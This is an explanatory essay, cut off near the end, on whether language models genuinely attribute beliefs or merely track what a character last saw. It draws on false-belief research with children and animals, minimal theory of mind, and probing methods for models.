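# Do AI systems attribute beliefs, or only keep track of what someone last saw?

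## The false-belief task and a simple way to pass it

The false-belief task is a test from developmental psychology. A character in a story misses some change, and the test-taker has to say what the character now believes, or what the character will do because of that belief. Psychologists designed the task to find out when children come to understand that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. They call the broader ability to reason about other minds "theory of mind". Researchers have since adapted the task for other animals and, more recently, for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

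Most versions of the task use a story about an object that gets moved. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave people and a language model passages like this one. Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read more of his book.

The book is in the basket, but Sean will look for it in the box. Adults rarely have to think about where Sean will look, but young children consistently get it wrong by naming the place where the book really is. According to the *Theory of Mind* entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

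Sean believes the book is in the box, which is also the last place he saw it. A solver could give the right answer every time by tracking only where Sean last saw the book, without any notion of belief.

### Why the character has to be wrong

The false-belief task grew out of an argument about chimpanzees. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, pointed out how hard it would be to tell. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate this difficulty in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose an animal knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees another animal searching for food. It can predict that the other will go to the basket just from knowing the chocolate is there, without considering what the other animal thinks. But if the searcher is wrong about where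 the chocolate is, that prediction will be wrong too, and the observer has to use something other than the chocolate's location.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into an experiment in 1983. Their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, describes children aged three to nine watching two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and someone moved it while he was away. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of 4–6-year-olds and 86% of 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the 4–6-year-olds had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly.

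The version that became standard came two years later. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used two dolls, Sally and Anne, and a marble that moves from Sally's basket to Anne's box. They asked where Sally will look for the marble and, as controls, where it really is and where it was in the beginning. The questions about Sally and about the beginning have the same answer, the basket. Yet 16 of the 20 autistic children answered the question about the beginning correctly and the question about Sally incorrectly, on both trials. So passing the task requires connecting the old location to Sally, not just remembering it.

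A solver who always names the first hiding place will pass a test made up only of false-belief stories. Adding a true-belief condition prevents this. In the true-belief version of the Sean story, Sean watches Anna move the book and only then goes to the kitchen, so the right answer becomes the basket. He leaves and comes back in both versions, so the rule "if someone has left the room, name the old place" fails as well. In a set with equal numbers of both versions, a solver who always names the first hiding place scores 50%, and so does a solver who always names where the book is now.

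Trott and colleagues also controlled the wording. They wrote 12 story templates in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. Every passage mentions the two locations equally often, and the set balances which one comes first and which comes last. Half of the passages end on a thought ("Sean thinks the book is in the") and half on an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the same passages. These are good controls against position, word frequency and a bias towards reality, but a solver can still pass by keeping good track of who saw what.

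### The record strategy

Such a solver needs a last-observation record, which links an agent and an object to the state in which the agent last observed the object. The procedure for keeping and using this record is short.

1. Keep an entry for where each object really is, and a separate entry for each pair of agent and object.
2. When an object moves, update its real location.
3. When an agent observes an object, overwrite that agent's entry with what the agent observes.
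4. Otherwise leave the agent's entry alone.
5. To say where the object is, read off the real location. To say where an agent will look for it, read off the agent's entry.

The real state of object *o* is *s*(*o*), and agent *a*'s entry for it is *r*(*a*, *o*). Each event sets *r*(*a*, *o*) to *s*(*o*) if *a* observes *o*, and otherwise leaves *r*(*a*, *o*) unchanged.

The true-belief version runs as follows.

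| What happens | Book really in | Sean's entry | Anna's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sean puts the book in the box | box | box | none |
| Anna comes into the room | box | box | none |
| Sean watches Anna move the book to the basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Sean leaves for the kitchen | basket | basket | basket |
| Sean comes back | basket | basket | basket |

Sean's entry at the end is "basket", so the procedure correctly predicts that he will look in the basket. In the false-belief version, the departure comes before the move.

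| What happens | Book really in | Sean's entry | Anna's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sean puts the book in the box | box | box | none |
| Anna comes into the room | box | box | none |
| Sean leaves for the kitchen | box | box | none |
| Anna moves the book to the basket | basket | box | basket |
| Sean comes back | basket | box | basket |

Now his entry is "box", and the procedure gives the right answer again. *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking* (Lages and Scheel, 2016) describes the Sally story in the same way: the link between Sally, her toy and its first location stays valid until she realises the toy has gone.

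The prediction in the last row of the second table depends on Sean being unable to see into the basket from the door when he returns to the room. If he could, step 3 would overwrite his entry and the prediction would be wrong. The passage doesn't describe what he can see on his return, so a solver has to work that out from general knowledge about baskets and doors. Deciding who observes what is probably the hardest part of the task, so the record strategy takes some competence to run even though the records themselves are simple.

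However, Sean's final entry in the second table records where he last saw the book, not a belief about where it is. He last saw it in the box, and that remains true after Anna moves it. The solver can go through the whole story without representing anybody as mistaken. To predict where Sean will look, it needs one generalisation about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them.

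This kind of substitution is common. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, compare it to the way someone with no concept of a toxin can avoid toxic food, within limits, by keeping track of foul odours. They ask whether something could stand in for belief as odour does for toxicity, and they propose a belief-like relation called registration, which is close to the record.

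With one added rule, the record is also enough to answer a harder question from the original experiment. After the children had said where the character would search, Wimmer and Perner told them that he wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend truthfully where it was. Children who had answered the search question correctly then said, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. These answers could come from reasoning about his belief and his goal, but because the story has only two hiding places, they could also come from a rule that gives the recorded place for a friend and the other place for a rival.

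Some would dispute that this falls short of understanding minds. Aaron Norby and a co-author object to the field's fixation on false beliefs, and argue that what matters is tracking another agent's understanding of the world and keeping it separate from one's own. The record arguably does both, so the disagreement is partly about what to call understanding minds. Perner and Roessler (2012) set a stricter standard in *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*, where they hold that the traditional task requires explicitly considering the agent's own perspective on his reasons for acting. Children may pass it that way, but the two tables show only that a solver can produce the same answers without considering that perspective.

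### What would show that a system does more

Belief attribution here means representing an agent as taking something to be so, wherever the agent got the idea. Moved-object stories cannot show whether a system does this, because in every one of them a record of what the agent last saw gives the same answer as the agent's belief. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that beliefs and simpler belief-like states lead to identical expectations "in a limited but useful range of situations". The evidence has to come from situations outside that range, where a system that attributes beliefs would do something that a record could not.

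Small changes to the Sean story can make his belief differ from what he last saw. Suppose a flatmate texts Sean in the kitchen that Anna has put the book on the shelf, and the flatmate is wrong. Sean will go to the shelf, but his entry is still "box", because he has observed nothing new about the book. Or suppose Anna clears all books onto the shelf every evening, and Sean comes home late on the one evening when she forgot. He will probably try the shelf first because he expects the book to be there, but his entry is again a different location.

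Someone who has seen everything correctly can still infer something false. Lages and Scheel had people watch a card game in which one player secretly picks a suit to collect and the other has to work out the suit from the first player's choices. The first player can bluff by passing up a card of the chosen suit early on. The second player then forms a false belief about the suit, although no card was secretly moved and everything the second player observed was accurate. A record of those observations would therefore not contain the false belief.

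This matters in practice because much of what people believe about a train time, a drug's side effects or a company's refund policy comes from something they read, heard or assumed. An assistant that only recorded what each person last saw would have no record of such beliefs, or an outdated one. It would probably fall back on what it takes to be true itself, so it would treat a misinformed person as if they already knew the facts and leave out the correction they most need. A system that attributes beliefs from any source should do better, including in situations nobody thought to test. So knowing which kind of system one has helps predict its mistakes.

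Adding a rule that overwrites Sean's entry whenever someone tells him where the book is would fix each case, as long as Sean trusts the flatmate. If he doesn't, the rule would also have to take into account what else he thinks. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, treat a theory of mind as a small programming language with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which one can write a program for any social situation. The five steps above look more like a single program for stories about hidden objects. Researchers disagree about whether language models have the program or something closer to the language. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 models, notes considerable debate over whether the false-belief task is a valid measure for them at all.

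### Looking inside a language model

Researchers studying children have to judge from behaviour and fairly coarse brain measurements, but those studying a language model can also read and change its internal state directly. Readers need a few terms to follow that work.

A *language model* is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots are language models with further training. Trott and colleagues gave a model the words "Sean thinks the book is in the" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket".

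The model represents each word of a passage as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. It computes them in a series of stages, called *layers*. Each layer revises the lists from the layer before, partly by drawing in information from earlier words. By a middle layer, the numbers for "Sean" in the final sentence can include information about a box mentioned several sentences earlier. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which representations of the real situation formed in the earliest layers, while representations of a character's belief formed only in the middle layers.

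A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from the activations. A researcher runs the model on many stories, saves the activations from one layer at one word, and trains the classifier to tell from those numbers whether, say, Sean's answer should be the box or the basket. If the classifier also succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

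An *interchange intervention* tests whether a model uses a particular part of its activations to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on two stories, one in which Sean left the book in a box and one in which he left it in a drawer. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces part of its activations with the corresponding part from the second run. If the model now answers "drawer", that part controls the answer.

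Neither probing nor swapping can show by itself whether a model represents what Sean believes or only what he last saw. A probe could recover "box" from either kind of representation, and swapping that representation would change the answer in both cases. Distinguishing the two still requires stories in which what Sean thinks differs from what he last saw.

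## What attributing a belief adds to remembering what someone saw

The last-observation record is one of several lean accounts that psychologists and philosophers have proposed to explain how infants, animals and busy adults handle some false-belief situations, possibly without thinking about beliefs. The accounts differ in what the solver keeps track of. One of them gives the right answer in the story about Sean's book but fails when the room has a third hiding place.

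### Registration, step by step

Butterfill and Apperly developed the most detailed lean account, which they call a minimal theory of mind. They start with a creature that can represent only bodily movements and add one idea at a time until it can pass a false-belief task.

The creature first groups movements by their goals. A goal here is an outcome, such as Sean having the book in his hand, not an intention in Sean's head. On the simplest version, an outcome is a movement's goal if movements of that type have produced it before and this movement is happening partly because they did.

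The next concept is the agent's *field*, roughly the set of objects the agent is in a position to perceive. Whether the book is in Sean's field depends on how near it is, the lighting, which way he is facing and whether anything opaque is in the way. Sean is *encountering* an object when it is in his field. Encountering covers roughly the same cases as seeing, but it is only a relation between an agent and an object, and it leaves out how the object looks. If a straight stick appears bent in water, Sean simply encounters the stick. The creature can now use the principle that nobody can act on an object they have never encountered, which already gives it a reason to hide food from a rival.

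*Registration* adds a location. Sean registers the book in the box if he most recently encountered it there. In the record's notation, *r*(Sean, book) = box, and the registration is correct as long as *r*(Sean, book) = *s*(book).

Butterfill and Apperly then make correct registration a condition of successful action. The creature can now predict that Sean won't manage to get the book if he registers it in the wrong place, and can infer from his success that he registered it correctly. A creature at this stage could spoil a rival's chances of getting food by moving it while the rival is away, but it couldn't predict where the rival would look.

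The last step treats registration as a cause of action, so that an agent acts as if the object were where the agent registers it. The creature can now predict that Sean will go to the box. *From behaviour reading to (minimal) theory of mind*, Butterfill's handout on an earlier version of the theory, lists Wimmer and Perner's original task among the applications of this step.

Registration goes slightly further than the last-observation record and depends less strictly on encountering than its first definition suggests, because the later principles override the earlier ones when they conflict. Suppose Sean last encountered the book in the box, then comes back, walks straight to the basket and takes the book out. His entry in the record would be "box" until he opened the basket, but the principle about success lets a solver infer that he had already registered the book in the basket, perhaps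 because somebody had told him it was there.

### Associations, awareness and the perceptual access rule

In 2005, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed a simpler explanation of why infants look longer at some endings of a false-belief scene than at others. On their account, an infant who sees Sean, the book and the box together forms an *agent-object-location association*. The infant then looks longer at an ending with a new combination because it takes more processing than one that repeats the original. The infant needn't register that Sean saw anything. If Sean's presence is enough to form the association, it will form even when he has his back to the book, whereas a last-observation record would stay empty.

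Perner and Ruffman also suggested that infants might learn the behavioural rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Christensen and Michael, in *From Two Systems to a Multi-Systems Architecture for Mindreading*, describe this approach as linking one behaviour to another through statistical learning, with no mental state in between.

Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that monkeys and other non-human primates represent *awareness relations*. On this theory, a monkey can represent another individual as aware of something only if the monkey itself takes it to be true. While the book is in the box, the monkey can represent Sean as aware of that. Once Anna moves the book, the monkey no longer takes "the book is in the box" to be true, so the relation ends and nothing replaces it. The monkey then has no expectation about where Sean will look.

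William Fabricius and his colleagues think that many four- and five-year-olds use a *perceptual access rule*, by which someone who sees knows and will get it right, while someone who doesn't see doesn't know and will get it wrong. With two hiding places, the rule gives the correct answer, because if the book is in the basket, the only way to be wrong is to look in the box. The proposal is controversial, and *Perceptual Access Reasoning*, by Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, responds to three commentators who offered other explanations of the group's findings.

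We can distinguish this rule from the record by retelling the false-belief version with a third hiding place in the room, a drawer that nobody uses.

| What the solver uses | What it holds about Sean | Where Sean will look |
|---|---|---|
| Last-observation record or registration | he last saw the book in the box | box |
| Agent-object-location association | a link between Sean, the book and the box | box, as the familiar combination |
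| Awareness relation | nothing, once the book has moved | no prediction |
| Perceptual access rule | he did not see the move | box or drawer |

The perceptual access rule excludes the basket but doesn't favor the box over the drawer. A solver that picks at random among the remaining places will be right half the time here, and 1/(*k* − 1) of the time with *k* hiding places. A solver with a record of what the person last saw will name the box regardless of the number of hiding places.

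The rule can also fail in the true-belief version, in which Sean watches the move before he leaves. It correctly predicts that he will look in the basket if having seen the move earlier counts. But if the solver considers only what Sean can see when he comes back, the rule wrongly predicts that he will look somewhere else, because he can't see into the basket.

### What belief attribution adds

Attributing beliefs goes beyond all of these accounts in four ways. First, a belief can come from something other than seeing, as the flatmate's text to Sean showed.

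Priya reads on an old poster that the ferry leaves at four, but it now leaves at three. She will turn up at half past three and miss it.

Priya has never seen this ferry leave, so a record of what she saw doesn't include its departure time. She did see the poster, but to predict from this that she will go to the quay, a solver has to assume that she now believes the poster's information about the ferry.

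A belief can also be about something that was never the case.

> Leah hears a shutter bang and thinks there is a burglar in the attic.
> She will ring the police, although the attic has been empty all evening.

No past state of the attic matches what Leah thinks, so the solver has nothing to copy into her entry. A relational account has a further problem, because a relation can hold only between things that exist, and there is no burglar. Butterfill and Apperly list this limit among the differences between registration and belief.

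Belief is also *aspectual*, meaning that someone can believe something about an object under one description but not under another. Low and colleagues illustrate this with Venus, which people have called both the morning star and the evening star.

Lucy believes that the morning star is above the horizon. She may not believe that the evening star is, although they are the same planet.

Registration can't distinguish between two ways of thinking of the same person. Butterfill and Apperly show why with the example of Mitch and a woman who goes by two names, Charly and Samantha. If Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha in Baltimore, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. In the notation, if *o* = *o*′ then *r*(*a*, *o*) = *r*(*a*, *o*′). The same inference about belief is invalid, since Mitch may not know that Charly is Samantha.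 A system that tracks only registration couldn't explain why he would still search for Samantha.

This argument assumes that the solver keeps one entry per object. A solver that works from text could instead keep one entry per name, with separate entries for "Charly" and "Samantha". It would distinguish Mitch's two attitudes without understanding aspectuality. But it would fail when Mitch finds out that Charly is Samantha, because he would then expect to find Samantha in Baltimore, and the solver's entry for "Samantha" would not have changed. A fair test of a language model therefore needs some characters who discover such an identity, as well as some who don't know about it.

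Finally, beliefs combine with one another and with goals.

> Omar thinks the corner shop shuts at five, and he thinks it is ten past.
> He wants milk, so he will go to the petrol station.

Neither of Omar's beliefs predicts this alone. If he thought it was half past four, he would go to the corner shop. If he kept both beliefs but wanted to avoid the shopkeeper, he would feel free to walk past the shop. A system can store both beliefs as entries, but to predict what Omar will do, it has to work out what follows from them together. Butterfill and Apperly describe beliefs and similar attitudes as interacting in "uncodifiably complex ways", and they give registration the much simpler job of setting the location that an action aims at. Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, as when Omar thinks that his wife thinks the shop is open.

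Of these four additions, sensitivity to other sources of belief is the easiest to imitate, because it can be done by adding more ways for an entry to change. Combination is probably the hardest, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of entries.

### The logical problem

Critics of research on animal minds have an argument, which philosophers call the logical problem, that could undermine any attempt to detect belief attribution from behaviour. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and the philosopher Robert Lurz developed its best-known versions. For Sean and the book, it goes as follows.

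1. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so a solver that attributes one must infer it from an observable cue, such as Sean being in the kitchen when the book moved.
2. The solver then uses the inferred belief to predict what Sean will do.
3. The cue is therefore enough, given what the solver has learned, to settle the prediction.
4. A different solver could learn to go straight from that cue to that prediction, with no belief in between.
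5. Both solvers would give the same answer in any test that relies on that cue, so the answer can't show that either of them attributes beliefs.

Butterfill and Apperly accept that there is no limit in principle to what such shortcuts could predict. They imagine a demon that could predict what people will do next without any theory of mind, because it knows everyone's entire behavioural history and every regularity in it. Their own proposal faces the same problem. Spaulding (2013) argues in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”* that someone who explains behaviour by rules such as "people look for objects where they last left them" could accept all of Butterfill and Apperly's principles without contradiction.

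The argument is convincing for any single test, but covering many tests takes a large number of direct rules. Suppose five kinds of cue can reveal what Sean thinks about the book, and what he thinks affects six kinds of behaviour. Linking every cue to every behaviour takes 30 rules, while linking each cue and each behaviour to one state in the middle takes 11. The psychologist Andrew Whiten calls such a state an intervening variable. Christensen and Michael add that the factors also interact, so the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 situations, and 20 give more than a million.

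Ruffman replies that a solver that attributes beliefs has to take all the same circumstances into account to work out the belief, and then has to represent the belief as well. Christensen and Michael answer that a solver that understands how seeing, wanting and acting affect one another can model a new situation on the spot, while a solver with direct rules needs a suitable rule in advance.

This reply seems right about infants, who have little experience from which to learn thousands of rules. It is less convincing for a language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text and can store many specific patterns. Attributing a belief is also no more economical than keeping the record, since *r*(Sean, book) is an intervening variable too, linking the events Sean observed to several things he might do. In the comments on the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal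 Theory of Mind"*, on the philosophy blog Brains, Butterfill accepts that an intervening variable need not be mental. For example, something a person has eaten can link one behaviour to another.

In the same discussion, the philosopher Cameron Buckner responds differently, suggesting that we ask what a solver can learn as well as what it can do now. A solver that represents a hidden state should be able to keep learning new signs of that state, with no fixed limit. Suppose it learns that a red lamp outside a studio means the person inside can hear the news. If it then correctly predicts what that person will say, buy and worry about, without separate training on each, a set of direct rules is no longer a good explanation of its predictions.

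Buckner also thinks the sceptics expect too much. If researchers applied the same standard to human adults, he argues, most experiments would show only that adults respond to appearances. Zawidzki, in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, similarly argues that people can represent toxins even though they detect them through smell and taste. Likewise, a solver that infers Sean's belief from where he was standing may represent more than where he was standing.

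Butterfill and Apperly suggest asking for explanations instead of predictions. On their view, a child who explains that Maxi searched the cupboard because he thought the chocolate was there has at least a minimal theory of mind. This test works less well for language models, because the text they learn from is full of people explaining actions by what someone thought. A model could plausibly produce the right explanation by the same kind of shortcut that is at issue in the logical problem for predictions.

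Evidence about belief attribution is therefore still possible despite the logical problem, but it has to come from new cues and new combinations. More Sean stories would only test the same shortcut again.

### The extension problem

Someone who thinks a record of what an agent last saw is enough can respond to each new kind of false belief by adding to the record. John Michael raised this difficulty with Butterfill in the *Brains* discussion. In some experiments, infants seem to expect an agent to act on something she has heard, although she never encountered the object in its new place. If registering an object in a place just means having last encountered it there, the theory can't explain those results. Butterfill answered that the theory's principles together define registration, so having last encountered the object there is only part of the definition. Michael then asked whether anything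 still limits how an agent can come to register something. Butterfill replied that registration, like belief, must have several possible sources.

A rule for hearsay, such as the one that would cover the flatmate's text, sets *r*(*a*, *o*) to *v* when someone tells *a* that *o* is at *v*. The object may never have been at *v*, so the entry now stores whatever information the agent has received about the object, true or false, rather than a state the agent observed. That makes it much more like a belief.

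More rules could cover signs, habits and guesses, but they would soon conflict. Suppose Sean saw the book in the box this morning, his flatmate says it is on the shelf, and Anna usually tidies it into the drawer. Where Sean thinks the book is depends on what else he thinks about his flatmate and Anna, so the rule for one entry has to depend on other entries. Christensen and Michael predict that the number of rules will then grow very rapidly.

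Remembering what someone saw may even be enough to handle mistakes about identity. Butterfill and Apperly proposed a test with a puppet that looks like one person from one side and like someone else from the other. An onlooker who never sees both sides at once takes it for two puppets. After the puppet has left, the onlooker reaches behind the screen for the second one. They argue that an infant who isn't surprised by this would be attributing a false belief about identity. Zawidzki replies that the infant might treat the two faces as two objects stuck together, and take the onlooker to have missed the connection. The infant would then need only an entry for the connection in its record of what the onlooker has seen. He concludes that the test is decisive only if we know how the infant divides the world into objects, which is very hard to find out from behaviour.

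With enough additions, a record could match belief attribution on any finite list of tests, but each addition makes the record account less informative. In the case of Priya and the ferry, the simple record from the previous section predicts that the solver won't know when she will turn up. If the record can gain a new kind of entry after each result, the account predicts nothing until someone specifies which kinds it has. A comparison is therefore worthwhile only if the defender of the record account fixes the rules before the test.

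### When a record becomes belief attribution

Butterfill and Apperly find the answer in what the solver still can't do. A solver with a minimal theory of mind may improve in many ways and still fail on problems involving mistaken identity. In *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (2016), they compare this with infants' sense of number. Infants can keep exact track of up to about three objects. As they grow, they use this ability to search boxes and to choose which one to crawl towards, but the limit doesn't change. A similarly fixed limit in reasoning about minds would suggest that a simple process was supporting increasingly sophisticated behaviour.

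Zawidzki asked in the *Brains* discussion how to tell such a limit from an ordinary shortage of memory or attention, which could also make a solver with a full concept of belief fail. Butterfill's answer is to give the solver an equally demanding task that doesn't involve belief, and to check that it understands identity. Both checks are easy to apply to a language model, since one can ask it directly about the two names.

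Butterfill and Apperly use a more demanding answer, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, as their standard for representing beliefs "as such". On this view, a belief is an attitude to a proposition. Perception can cause and justify it, it interacts with other beliefs and with desires, and it can cause and justify what the person does. Adding entries to a record would never meet this standard, because nothing in a record makes an entry reasonable or unreasonable. If a reliable friend tells Sean that the book has moved and he still thinks it is in the box, he is making a mistake in his reasoning. A solver with an extended record could predict that he will search the box, but it could not represent that he should have changed his belief.

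Christensen and Michael think this standard is too demanding. They suspect that belief representation can be simpler and more varied, and that children reach it gradually by learning how perception, motivation and action fit together. In their view, it is enough that a solver understands that an agent can get information from very different sources, keep it, and use it to guide varied behaviour even when the information is wrong, because "this essentially amounts to representing beliefs". They are arguing against Ruffman, who had extended his behaviour rules to cover an agent who hears where something is.

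They also argue that Butterfill and Apperly's account requires more than the two admit. When Sally walks towards an empty box, her movements don't show whether she wants the doll or the box. To identify her goal, the solver has to combine what Sally registers with what she wants, and combining mental states was supposed to be beyond a minimal theory of mind.

In their 2016 paper, Butterfill and Apperly reply with a simple model of preference that gives each agent a number for each pair of outcomes. The number goes up whenever the agent could have pursued either outcome and pursued the first. Once it is high enough, the solver predicts that the agent won't pursue the second. If a caterpillar has kept choosing cheese over an apple, and it registers the cheese on the left, the solver predicts that it will go left. This shows that a solver can combine a record with a goal using quite simple rules.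 However, Butterfill and Apperly expect to need further principles linking preferences, registrations and goals, which is the kind of growth Christensen and Michael objected to.

Zawidzki suspects that Butterfill and Apperly think the difference is one of degree, so that tracking beliefs in more and more situations gradually turns into representing them. He objects that experiments could then hardly distinguish their theory from the rival view that infants have a concept of belief from the start. Butterfill is undecided about where the mental begins and allows that it may be a matter of degree. He has also withdrawn the 2013 paper's claim that registrations are not representations, which made the boundary look sharper. A registration can be correct or incorrect, and on some views anything with that property is a representation.

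Christensen and Michael's less demanding standard, with aspectuality added, is more useful for a question about AI systems. A solver that meets it will make good predictions about misinformed people, even if it can't judge them unreasonable. It should get credit only for handling sources of belief and combinations of beliefs that it had no rule for. For example, Sean might pick up a belief from an unfamiliar kind of sign, and that belief might matter only because of something else he thinks.

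One could check whether a hand-written program attributes beliefs or only tracks what someone last saw by reading its rules. One contributor to the *Brains* discussion, writing years before today's chatbots, doubted that anyone had built a serious program for reasoning about beliefs and desires, because almost any information can be relevant to what someone thinks. The contributor expected workable programs to need simplifying assumptions, which would lead to characteristic mistakes. If a language model relies on such assumptions, they came from training and nobody chose them, so researchers have to look for them in its mistakes and internal states.

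## Experiments with children, adults and animals that separate the two

Psychologists were trying to distinguish attributing beliefs from keeping records long before anyone asked about language models. One of their methods is to look for a particular mistake. If part of our ability to predict other people relies on registration, it should fail, even in adults, when the person whose behavior we are predicting mistakes one object for two. Butterfill and Apperly call a fixed weakness like this a *signature limit*. To find one, researchers need two tasks that differ as little as possible, and people who pass one and fail the other.

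### A robot with two colours

Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, filmed such a pair of tasks and showed them to 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 university students. In both films, an actor stands behind a screen that has two windows, with a box beside each window. The windows light up and a beep sounds to signal that the actor is about to reach for something. A camera recorded where the participants looked during the next 1.75 seconds. Then the film stopped and the experimenter asked which box the actor would look in.

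One film is an ordinary moved-object story. A puppet puts a ball in one box, the actor turns away to answer a telephone, and the puppet moves the ball to the other box. The second film has a robot dog that is red on one side and blue on the other. In one version, earlier clips show the actor always reaching for blue things.

1. The robot crosses from the left box to the right box with its blue side towards the actor. The participants see the red side.
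2. Inside the right box, where only the participants can see it, the robot spins round and shows both colours.
3. The robot crosses back to the left box, this time with its red side towards the actor.

The actor has seen something blue go into the right box and something red come out. He should think there are two robots and the blue one is still in the right box, so he should reach there, although the box is empty. A solver with one entry per object would instead predict that he reaches left, because there is only one robot and he last saw it going left.

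| | Moved object: first look correct | Identity: first look correct | Moved object: answer correct | Identity: answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 94% | 6% | 31% | 13% |
| Four-year-olds | 100% | 6% | 75% | 56% |
| Adults | 90% | 25% | 100% | 95% |

Fourteen of the 20 adults looked at the wrong box in the identity film and then named the right one. Low and Watts conclude that people have a fast system that tracks registration and guides where they look, and a slower one that represents beliefs and guides what they say.

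Low and Watts also consider a simple behaviour rule, that the actor reaches for whatever is blue. The participants saw the blue side go into the left box, so this rule would explain where they looked. Low and Watts reply that the same adults and four-year-olds didn't follow the rule in their answers. That reply is weak because, on Low and Watts's own account, looks and answers come from different systems, so the rule might guide only one of them.

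Another possibility is that the identity film is harder. Participants have to work out which colour the actor sees, and they learn about the second colour late. Low and colleagues describe a later version that showed both colours before the robot first moved, and adults still looked at the wrong box. However, that box, the left one, is also where the robot really is. Someone who hadn't worked out the actor's belief in time and looked towards the robot would make the same mistake as someone using registration. So the films are good evidence that quick looks don't reflect the actor's mistakes about identity, but weaker evidence that those looks depend on registration.

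Simpler tasks show a similar contrast. Adults take longer to say how many dots they can see on a wall if a figure in the picture sees a different number, which suggests that they keep track of what the figure sees. But Low and colleagues report no such interference when the figure sees a numeral as a 9 and the participant sees it as a 6. Hegedüs and Király (2022), in *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information*, cite contrary evidence that eight-year-olds and adults do spontaneously take in how something looks to another person.

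### False belief or plain ignorance

The near-perfect anticipatory looking in the moved-object film is also in doubt. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) report in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* that attempts to repeat such experiments with infants, children and adults have mostly failed.

One experiment tested 81 children aged about three or four. A puppet bear lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box. The children heard the bear climbing the stairs to fetch her food, and had to catch her in a sieve at the bottom of the slide she would use. In the true-belief condition, she saw the food go into one box and then saw another puppet move it. In the false-belief condition, she saw only the first event, and in the ignorance condition she saw neither.

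The ignorance condition tests the perceptual access rule. That rule gives the same answer in the ignorance and false-belief conditions, because the bear missed the move in both. A record of what the bear last saw has an entry only in the false-belief condition.

The children looked first at the full box 77% of the time when the bear had seen everything, 43% when she had a false belief and 51% when she was ignorant. The last two figures were at chance and did not differ significantly. The children therefore took some account of what the bear had seen, but they showed little sign of expecting her to go back to the old place.

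With one trial per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Barone and colleagues also scored total looking time from −1 (looking only at the empty side) to 1 (looking only at the full side). The averages were 0.33 for true belief, 0.13 for ignorance and −0.06 for false belief. We would expect this order from a record of what someone last saw, although the ignorance score did not differ reliably from either of the others.

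Infants may not even link what was last seen to the person who saw it. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* reports that infants seem to extend one agent's belief to other agents. The paper acknowledges that the infants may be using the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it, without checking who saw it. An infant using this rule would expect Anna to look in the box because Sean last saw the book there.

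### Infants and mistaken identity

Some experiments suggest that infants can get past the identity limit years before they can answer a question about Sally. In one, 18-month-olds saw two toy penguins, one in a single piece and one that came apart, and seemed to work out that a woman was mistaken about which one was in front of her. Critics objected that both penguins were there throughout, so the infants may have been thinking only about which kinds of toy were present.

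In another experiment, 17-month-olds watched a thief take a rattling toy while its owner was out and leave a silent one in its place. They looked longer when the silent toy didn't resemble the stolen one. The researchers thought the infants expected the thief to give the owner a false belief about which toy it was. Low and colleagues find this implausible, because the thief could instead have taken one of at least three rattling toys from a closed box, and the owner would discover the swap as soon as she shook the toy.

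They put more weight on an experiment about helping. An agent sees a toy rabbit go into a box. While she is either watching or away, someone takes it out, turns it into a carrot and puts it back. The agent then sees the carrot move to a second box, and afterwards struggles to open the first. If she missed the transformation, she probably wants the rabbit, which she thinks is still there, so a helpful child should open the second box. If she watched it, she knows that the toy has moved and must want the first box for some other reason. Most toddlers opened the first box in both cases. They did distinguish the two cases when the agent had missed only a change of place.

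Kampis and Kovács (2022), in *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, got a different result with 14-month-olds. Infants search a box for longer if they think something is still in it, so Kampis and Kovács tested whether another person's belief would affect how long the infants searched. Psychologists call such an influence *altercentric*.

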